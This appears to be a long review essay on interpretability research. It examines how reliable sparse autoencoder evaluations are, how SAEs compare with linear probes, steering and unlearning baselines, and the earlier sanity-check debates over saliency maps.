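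If an SAE's latents were the model's own features, another SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025). They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, and found that only about 30 percent of latents were shared.

Earlier evidence had looked better, because Bricken and colleagues found counterparts in a second language model for their Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequence and base64 latents (base64 is a way of writing data as text), with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. But they acknowledged choosing these latents because they were easy to analyze, and a few good examples could not show what share of a dictionary would recur.

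Later studies made the instability look less damaging. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers found the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that recur across seeds. Two SAEs may therefore identify the same subspace but divide it along different axes. On this account, the subspace reflects something real about the model, but any one unstable latent is a partly arbitrary way of describing it.

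Ghosh and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. They counted how many latents in BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B closely matched those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share was 2 percent for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 29 percent for one trained on 50 million. Yet even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction and probing, and auto-interpretability was sometimes better with less data. Two SAEs can evidently get similar scores while sharing very few latents, so the scores are little help in deciding which dictionary, if either, is right.

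More data would not necessarily make the dictionaries converge. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents under certain conditions. One condition is that only one dictionary minimizes the training loss, apart from the order of its entries. Even then, feature absorption could keep that dictionary from containing the model's own features.

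### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers who propose a new type of SAE usually need to show that it beats the old ones, and since December 2024 many have used SAEBench for this. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures of general quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are male. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognizing one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for the other classes still work.

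Chanin trained four quite different SAEs and evaluated 28 snapshots of each. SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on when 500 latents were removed, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. SCR scores also fell for two of the four SAEs at a standard setting of 10 latents. On artificial data with known features, SCR scores were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many latents were removed.

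The audit also measured noise by running each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two single runs have to differ by at least about 3.9s for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
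| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On one-latent probing, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.03, which is below the threshold for the five-dataset test. Korznikov and colleagues used several seeds, so the threshold does not apply directly, but some of the controls may still have looked competitive because the tests were too noisy to separate them from trained SAEs. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the editing scores of trained SAEs and all the controls lay between 0.49 and 0.51.

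Noise is an even bigger problem when comparing similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, each of the three starts gave a different winner. A group that trained each variant only once could easily have reported a chance difference as an improvement.

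The most reliable measure was the 113-dataset version of probing. The audit left out the absorption test, which is meant to detect one particular fault, not to measure general quality.

The audit did not immediately change practice. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues still reported both SCR and TPP. They found that TPP scores hardly changed with the amount of training data and inferred that the property TPP is meant to measure needs relatively little data. Given the audit, it is equally plausible that TPP measures that property poorly.

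### Why the checks came late

Researchers relied on these scores for a long time, although checking them against a control was neither difficult nor expensive. Training a control takes only hours, and similar checks already existed. Anthropic had tried a shuffled network in 2023, and a 2018 test of saliency maps, an older tool for explaining image classifiers, had used random weights in much the same way.

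A better explanation is that most papers addressed a question that didn't seem to need a random control. A group with a new type of SAE wants to know whether it beats an existing type on the same language model. For that comparison, a score that every other paper reports is more useful than a better one that nobody else uses. All the groups then share a blind spot, as in the waiting-time model.

The baselines that researchers did use were also weaker than they seemed. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE latents with random directions that had no trained encoder. The frozen-decoder results show that a random dictionary is much harder to beat when it has one.

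Anthropic's own warning was easy to miss because it was in an appendix with a convincing explanation, while the main text emphasized how much better the trained model's latents were. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment, but their human ratings covered only 162 latents and neurons. Later SAEs had tens of thousands of latents or more, so other groups adopted the automated score, which they could apply at that scale, and mostly left out the human check that had exposed its weakness.

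Incentives probably mattered too. A random control can make a new method look worse but can't raise its scores, so a group hoping to publish an improvement has little reason to include one unless reviewers ask for it.

The surge of work eventually produced its own critics. Three of the four authors from Bristol had published work on a new kind of SAE in October 2024. All six people who wrote the frozen-dictionary paper had proposed another in 2025, claiming in the title that it uncovers "atomic features". Chanin coauthored both SAEBench and the paper on feature absorption. Building and comparing SAEs may have taught these researchers how little the scores could establish. If so, the criticism was a by-product of work on extending the method, as in the waiting-time model, but it was slow to arrive.

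### Lags, authors and computing

The discovery lag for the auto-interpretability score depends on what counts as a clear report. If Anthropic's appendix counts, the lag is zero. But that appendix presented the result as a curiosity with a known cause, and the first paper to present it as a general problem came 15 months later.

| Finding | Published | Lag | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks score like trained ones | January 2025 | 15 months | 4 |
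| Few latents recur across seeds | January 2025 | 15 months | 2 |
| Frozen dictionaries score nearly as well | February 2026 | 28 months | 6 |
| Two SAEBench measures fail an audit | May 2026 | 31 months | 1 |

The four papers have 13 authors between them. If each author had worked on them full time for six months, which is probably an overestimate, the work would have taken 6.5 person-years, or 1.3 group-years with five people in a group.

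A small team could also manage the computing. Each SAE in the frozen-dictionary study took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics card, so a trained SAE and its three controls would take two days. The study's main comparison used 40 SAEs (two types, each in four versions and at five levels of sparsity), or about 480 hours of training. Chanin trained 16 SAEs on real activations, using 9.6 billion tokens in total. At the same speed, this would take about 230 hours, not counting the SAEs trained on artificial data or the tests.

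Heap and colleagues trained well over 100 SAEs but used only 100 million tokens for most of them, a fifth as many as in the frozen-dictionary study. They also benefited from other groups' work, using training code and scoring software from EleutherAI. The scoring method dates from October 2024, three months before their paper, and is much cheaper than the procedure Anthropic used in 2023.

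## Comparisons with linear probes and other simple methods

Researchers can avoid unreliable scores by testing an SAE on a practical task against the methods people already use for it. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four teams ran such comparisons on three tasks: detecting a concept in a model's activations, steering a model's output toward a concept, and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Simpler methods usually did as well or better, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its SAE research because of the results.

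### Why a few latents might beat a dense probe

A dense linear probe learns a weight for every dimension of the activations. For Gemma-2-9B, which three of the four teams used, that means about 3,600 weights. With only a hundred labeled examples, many different sets of weights separate the two classes perfectly, and some of them will fail on new text. A sparse SAE probe uses only k selected latents:

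score = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₖcₖ + t

The c's are the latents' activations, the v's are learned weights, and t is a threshold. For k = 16, training sets only 17 numbers.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they expected sparse probes to have an advantage by dividing what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the training examples, a spurious correlation holds for all data of the same kind but not elsewhere, and the true signal holds everywhere. With enough data, any reasonable probe won't fit the noise, so its performance on new kinds of data depends on whether it learned the signal or the spurious correlations. The team expected harmful intent, for example, to be a simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, each with its own latent or small group of latents. A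 sparse probe would select those latents, while a dense probe could also learn many small spurious correlations.

There was also reason to expect SAE probes to do worse. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack, and they probably lose some because reconstruction is imperfect. An SAE probe can outperform a probe on the activations only if restricting it to a few concepts helps more than the lost information hurts, which is most likely when the training data are scarce or misleading.

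### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, focused on difficult conditions. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, and whether a tweet is happy. The probing measure that held up best in Chanin's later audit also used 113 datasets.

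For each text, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token. They selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to them. The competing methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors, decision trees and small neural networks, used the raw activations.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the team had simply reported whichever SAE probe did best on the test data, they could have mistaken luck for skill, because they had many SAEs to choose from. They asked instead what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing set of methods, an approach they called the "quiver of arrows". Let B be the set of ordinary methods and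 S the set of SAE probes. Then

gain = T(best of B and S) − T(best of B)

where "best" means the highest AUC on validation data, which the probes have not trained on, and T is the AUC on separate test data. The gain can be negative, because an SAE probe may look best in validation and then do worse on the test.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average gain was slightly negative. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected that, since a dense probe has little trouble with plentiful data. They then made the task harder in four ways:

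- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- class imbalance, with positive examples making up between 5 and 95 percent of the data
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- distribution shift, with test examples that differed systematically from the training examples

With scarce or unbalanced data, the procedure selected SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve. Under label noise and distribution shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage under label noise and often did worse under distribution shift.

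In one of the eight shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in French text after training on English text. One latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. The latent depended heavily on the wording, although it had seemed to represent a concept.

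They also asked a language model to rank the latents in some probes by relevance and removed those that looked spurious. In two cases this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it, so spurious latents accounted for only a small part of the drop.

The design favored ordinary probes in some ways. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main experiments on layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there, but a concept might have a cleaner latent in another layer. They also used only one type of classifier for the SAE probes. The main results still held on a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different research group, so they aren't specific to Gemma Scope.

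A further experiment compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Work by many groups over that period had improved reconstruction without clearly improving probing.

### Early successes that faded

Some early results from Kantamneni and colleagues favored SAEs. Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a dataset about biological misuse. Anthropic's probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted Anthropic's approach on a random selection of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes performed better rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent.

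But the SAE probe in this comparison used the whole text, while the ordinary probes used only one token. Anthropic had also given its ordinary probe the whole text, by taking the highest value of each activation dimension across the tokens. That works badly because a single dimension usually has no meaning by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns two directions, q and v. The direction q sets each token's weight, and v is used to predict the answer from the weighted activations. Once they added this baseline, SAE probes did better on only 8.7 percent of the datasets.

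SAEs also seemed good at revealing faults in data. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labeled grammatical. The combined vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on a quarter of the 1,000 sentences checked. In another dataset, of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space.

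The team later found that ordinary logistic regression could expose both faults. It flagged many of the same mislabeled sentences, and the other probe responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. SAEs kept some advantages. The single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences, and existing tools such as Neuronpedia made it easy to look up what a latent responds to. An SAE probe can also reveal several patterns at once, while an ordinary probe provides only one direction.

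A group that stopped after its first comparison could have published any of these results as a success. The stronger baselines took extra work, which the team had good reason to do only because it was trying to evaluate SAEs, not promote a new one.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task with direct safety value. Their probes had to detect harmful user requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past the model's refusals. A request counted as harmful even if the model complied.

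The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014, and a third set from new distributions had 3,850. The third set came from different datasets and had different jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a harmful instruction. The equivalent prompts in the training data asked how many words the instruction contained.

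A dense linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new distributions. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 latents could fit it and handle new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new distributions, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

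The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because Gemma Scope's chat SAEs were trained on ordinary text, not conversations. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also further trained the existing ones on chat data. Both approaches helped about equally but closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

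The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x, to separate the SAE's losses from the effect of using only a few latents. Performance barely changed on familiar data, but on the new distributions it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with an SAE trained further on chat data. If the 0.048 drop is a difference in AUC, the probe on the original activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in fewer than one pair in 1,000, and the probe on the reconstruction did so in about one in 20. The SAE's reconstruction apparently left out some of the information needed to recognize harmful intent.

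The team did find SAEs useful for cleaning data. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless dataset contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to detect question marks. Fixing this before the main comparison may have helped the dense probe, which could otherwise have learned the same shortcut. The finding also weakens the original argument for sparse probes, because a spurious pattern can have its own latent, which a sparse probe may select.

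Smith and colleagues could not tell why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The necessary latents might also be missing or impure, which better training could fix. They were more confident that linear probes are accurate enough, and take little enough compute, to monitor deployed models for unsafe behavior.

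### Steering and unlearning

To steer a model with an SAE, researchers increase a latent's activation, or add its direction to the model's activations, as the model writes. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration worked this way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

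One of the simple competitors, difference in means, requires no training beyond two averages:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

It detects the concept by computing w·x and steers by adding a multiple of w to the activations. *AxBench* also included LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the model's weights.

| Method | Detecting concepts (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
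|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labeled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as steering it with an SAE. Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from poor descriptions of its latents, since choosing the latent with labeled data raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. That change did not improve steering. SAE latents still steered the model better than the linear probe's direction did, although the probe was among the best detectors.

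The earliest of the four studies, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), tried to make two small Gemma models forget knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. It used multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly with the options in any of the 24 possible orders. Setting the relevant latents to zero had no useful effect, but setting them to negative values made the model forget some answers, in one case with almost no effect on anything else. Removing more knowledge required changing many latents. The model then lost more unrelated knowledge than it did with an existing fine-tuning method, although its predictions on ordinary text appeared to suffer less.

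### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. They called their own probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change, so they also relied on the results of Kantamneni, Wu and Farrell and their colleagues, and on known flaws such as feature absorption and latents that miss many of the cases they should cover. They also cited an Apollo Research study in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

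How rarely SAEs succeeded mattered as much as their failures. The team reasoned that any one task might be a poor fit for SAEs, but that if SAEs were a great advance, tasks on which they beat simple methods should be easier to find. The few clear successes involved narrow or artificial problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns in text).

In the announcement, Smith and colleagues still expected to use SAEs to explore unexplained behavior, and they thought Matryoshka SAEs had made real progress on absorption. But they suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, and they recommended that the remaining work focus less on reconstruction and sparsity and more on finding and understanding the method's limits. In the waiting-time model, following this recommendation would raise q, the share of the crowd's time that goes to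 testing.

The decision is an example of a field changing course only after several negative results. However, those results were not all independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan coauthored both the DeepMind study and the paper with 113 datasets, and Conmy coauthored the DeepMind study and the unlearning paper. Two of the papers also began as MATS projects. *AxBench*, led from Stanford, and the Apollo study provided the outside confirmation. Still, several of the researchers who worked on more than one paper had built Gemma Scope, so a bias in favor of their own earlier work would have made SAEs look better.

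### Whether probing tests what SAEs claim

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments did not test the central claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing left out, a sparse probe on its latents might generalize no better than a dense one. According to Marks, the experiments tested a claim about classification, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If that claim is false, the result counts against the usefulness of interpretability in general rather than against SAEs in particular.

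Nanda replied that the team had changed direction based on all the evidence together, and that its members disagreed about how much weight to give the probing study. Nanda would have been satisfied if SAEs had performed almost as well as the linear probe. The size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that the model did not represent harmful intent as a concept. Either way, SAEs had not helped with a task that matters.

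Smith and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection, writing that in hindsight they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new distributions. But the objection does not apply to their test of a dense probe on SAE reconstructions, because a restriction to a few concepts can't explain that probe's worse performance. The result is direct evidence that the SAE's decomposition was incomplete, which is one of the claims Marks thought the experiments had left untested.

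Marks proposed a different use for sparse autoencoders. Researchers may know that a classifier relies on gender when it should judge only a person's profession, but have no labeled data that separate the two. A person could read the descriptions of the autoencoder's latents and remove the latents that concern gender, whereas a linear probe would need the missing labels. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully in earlier work, but the much simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed but maintained that harder versions would still need interpretability. Another researcher doubted that such problems would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

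The two sides had also hoped for different things from SAEs. Some researchers wanted a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts that they could check for anything dangerous. Marks agreed that these researchers should change their minds a good deal, but had never counted on such a list and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even a vague and approximate version should already help. A member of the DeepMind team similarly described SAEs as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, comparable to clustering, rather than a way to discover the model's true directions.

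### Later improvements in steering

The case against SAE steering has weakened since *AxBench*. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. Some latents mainly detect a pattern in the text the model reads, while others mainly affect what it writes, and few do both. One latent detected the word "primary" reliably, but strengthening it made the model repeat the word "school". Another promoted words such as "hair", and strengthening it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. The difference between the two kinds of latent may explain why using labeled data to choose latents improved detection in *AxBench* but not steering.

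To find latents that affect the output, Arad and colleagues take the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. They strengthen the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the possible next tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, they calculate

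P = (1 − r/V)p

The output score is P with the latent strengthened minus P without the strengthening. It needs no labeled data and very little computation. High-scoring latents are mostly in the later layers.

| Steering score on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (*AxBench*) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (*AxBench*) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE (*AxBench*) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
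| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The selected latents scored about three times as high as the SAEs in *AxBench*, and not far below LoRA. However, only part of the improvement came from the selection. In layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before Arad and colleagues removed any latents. Removing latents also removes the concepts they stand for, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500 concepts. In a wider sample, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60 percent of latents. These results therefore show that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE can steer toward any concept a user chooses.

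Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions of latents with better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to look for latents whose activations matched users' tags, such as "baseball". They also tuned the steering strength for each latent. The labels described the latents' effects on the model's output surprisingly well, and on several of the sites steering did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*.

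Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the new labels, though. Prompting remained ahead, and it also scored better on the new labels than on the old ones, so some of the gain may come from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal and describe SAE steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products. Their procedure also needs labeled data, and working without labels was supposed to be one of the main advantages of SAEs.

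Researchers are still working on how to choose latents. *AxBench* attributed its low SAE scores partly to poor descriptions of the latents, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual statistical rankings don't reliably pick the latents that steer best either. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) partly predicts how hard a latent will be to steer with from the SAE's weights alone. Latents with many close neighbors in the dictionary behave differently from isolated ones, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value, but the prediction weakens in deep layers. The poor steering results originally reported for SAEs were thus partly due to how people chose latents, though the finding that prompting works better has held up.

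### Known and unknown concepts

The most systematic defense of SAEs is *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026), which accepts the negative results but limits their scope by distinguishing between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a concept, such as harmful intent or biological weapons, and uses the method to act on it. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question and looks for concepts that answer it. A concept counts as "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance, even if it is familiar.

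In one example, Movva and colleagues studied which headlines attract the most readers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting or the same procedure without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

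The other main example comes from Anthropic's work, which used a close relative of SAEs to study how language models produce their answers. A model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" became active before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed that it had. A researcher using a linear probe would have had to guess that "rabbit" was the word to look for.

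Peng and colleagues also explain why faulty latents can still be useful for discovery. Once researchers have found a concept through a latent, they can label the data for it directly and no longer need the latent. With feature absorption, a latent for words that start with S may miss "short". That makes it a poor detector, but researchers can still get the idea of looking at first letters from it.

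This defense helps less when a concept has no latent at all, which is most likely for rare concepts. Missing a hypothesis is more serious in a safety audit than in science, because it could mean overlooking a danger rather than losing an opportunity.

The distinction fits the results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of those results were known, and their coauthor Movva led the study behind one of their two main positive examples. Simple methods can also do discovery tasks. According to Marks, searching the training data by meaning did well in an exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden objective, a task that had seemed well suited to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also found unexpected faults in datasets using logistic regression. SAEs have passed fewer comparisons in discovery than they have failed in detection and steering, so discovery is best seen as their most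 promising use, but not yet an established one.

The disagreement is partly about which problems matter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument gives people who care mainly about known concepts no reason to do more SAE research, though they don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive on known concepts. Nanda thought most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery. He leaned toward making discovery the field's central focus but saw good arguments on both sides.

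### Dates, team sizes and computing

| Finding | Published | Lag | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning has similar or worse side effects than fine-tuning | October 2024 | 12 months | 3 |
| Steering is far less effective than prompting | January 2025 | 15 months | 8 |
| Probes gain nothing from SAEs in difficult conditions | February 2025 | 16 months | 5 |
| Probes for harmful intent do worse with SAEs | March 2025 | 17 months | 8 |

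The four studies had 21 different authors, three of whom worked on two studies. If every author had worked full time for six months on each of their studies, the total would be 12 person-years, or 2.4 group-years. That is almost certainly too high, since many of the authors were advisers. The first three studies had two leads each, and three people carried out the probing work at Google DeepMind. Six months of full-time work by these nine people comes to 0.9 group-years.

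Much of the lag came from waiting for suitable SAEs. All four teams used Gemma Scope, which came out in August 2024, and published two to seven months later. But as early as May 2024, Anthropic could have compared its Golden Gate Bridge model with an ordinary model prompted to keep mentioning the bridge. *AxBench* made that kind of comparison systematically eight months later.

Negative results of this kind were also rare. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, and they were surprised there were so few. Either few groups working on SAEs had tried such tasks, or some had tried, failed and not published their results.

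The tests needed little money or computing, but they relied on Gemma Scope, whose training took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. *AxBench* reported that generating an example cost less than $0.00006, so the roughly 108,000 training and test examples for one set of 500 concepts would cost under $7. Steering needed more computing, because each method had to generate answers to 10 instructions at 14 strengths for every concept, or 70,000 answers per layer. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole procedure for most of the Stack Exchange sites within a day on a single machine with high-end graphics cards, and for some sites on one consumer card.

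## Two methods that small skeptical teams undermined

Most of the people who exposed the limits of SAEs belonged to the large crowd that had built or used them. Two other interpretability methods lost much of their credibility because of work by small teams. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, were already in wide use when a team of six showed that some kinds barely depend on the classifier. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for what a language model believes, was a year old and had few users when another team of six proved that its training objective can't single out beliefs.

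### Saliency maps and their variants

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. If x is the list of pixel values and S(x) is the classifier's score for a class, such as a species of bird, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A pixel stands out if a small change to it would change the score a lot. These maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants that give clearer pictures:

- Guided Backprop (2014) works backward from the score to the pixels, as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.
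- Grad-CAM (2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer to make a coarse map of the important regions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backprop map to add detail.
- Integrated Gradients (2017) averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
- SmoothGrad (2017) averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image.

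As with SAEs, researchers had no right answers to check the maps against, and they often chose a method because its maps looked convincing. The methods spread beyond machine learning. One group used Guided Backprop in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound scans.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, October 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned. For a linear model with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights change it. The team applied the test to Inception v3, a public image classifier, randomizing its weights in 17 steps from the output layer to the first layer.

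In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels correctly. The network could only memorize these labels, so it did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how a network links images to labels should look very different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

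Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The failed methods' maps did not change even when every weight in the network was random. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a random network. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backprop maps did change, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The failed methods behaved much like an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

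Integrated Gradients fell in between. Randomizing the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so someone who looked only at the picture could have mistaken it for a real explanation. The result for Grad-CAM also depended on the measure, since its maps changed about as little as Guided Backprop's by one of the paper's similarity scores.

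### Why Guided Backprop redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel had reached a similar conclusion about Guided Backprop five months earlier by a different method. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), they analyzed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Let y be a small patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter and vᵢ the weight that connects it to the class score. Only filters with wᵢ·y > 0 are active, so the gradient for the patch is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over those filters. This gradient is noise because half the vᵢ are negative and the terms mostly cancel.

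Guided Backprop drops the terms with negative vᵢ. It is left with a positively weighted sum of filters that all point at least slightly toward y. If the filter entries are normally distributed with standard deviation c, the average contribution of a filter is proportional to

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where 1(·) is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. This average points in the direction of y itself. With enough filters, the map therefore approximately redraws the image, patch by patch, whichever class the researcher asks about. Nie and colleagues extended the argument to deeper random networks. In a trained network, they found that Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same when they asked about different classes.

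Other researchers had noticed this symptom in 2016 and 2017, including the inventors of Grad-CAM, who still combined their method with Guided Backprop to make Guided Grad-CAM. The crowd had seen part of the problem, but two small teams explained it and turned it into a test that anyone could run.

### Disputes about the tests

The first dispute began before the main paper appeared. A four-author workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made the broader claim that random and trained networks produce similar explanations across several methods, including Integrated Gradients. In June, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They traced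 the result for their method to two choices in the analysis.

One choice was to ignore the sign of each pixel's value, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the class. The other was to include black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical image of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients always gives these pixels a value of zero when the blank image is black. Two random maps that share that many zeros have a rank correlation of about 0.98, even if they have nothing else in common. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps for trained and random networks fell to about 0.4. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. The October paper reported results with and without signs and made a narrower claim.

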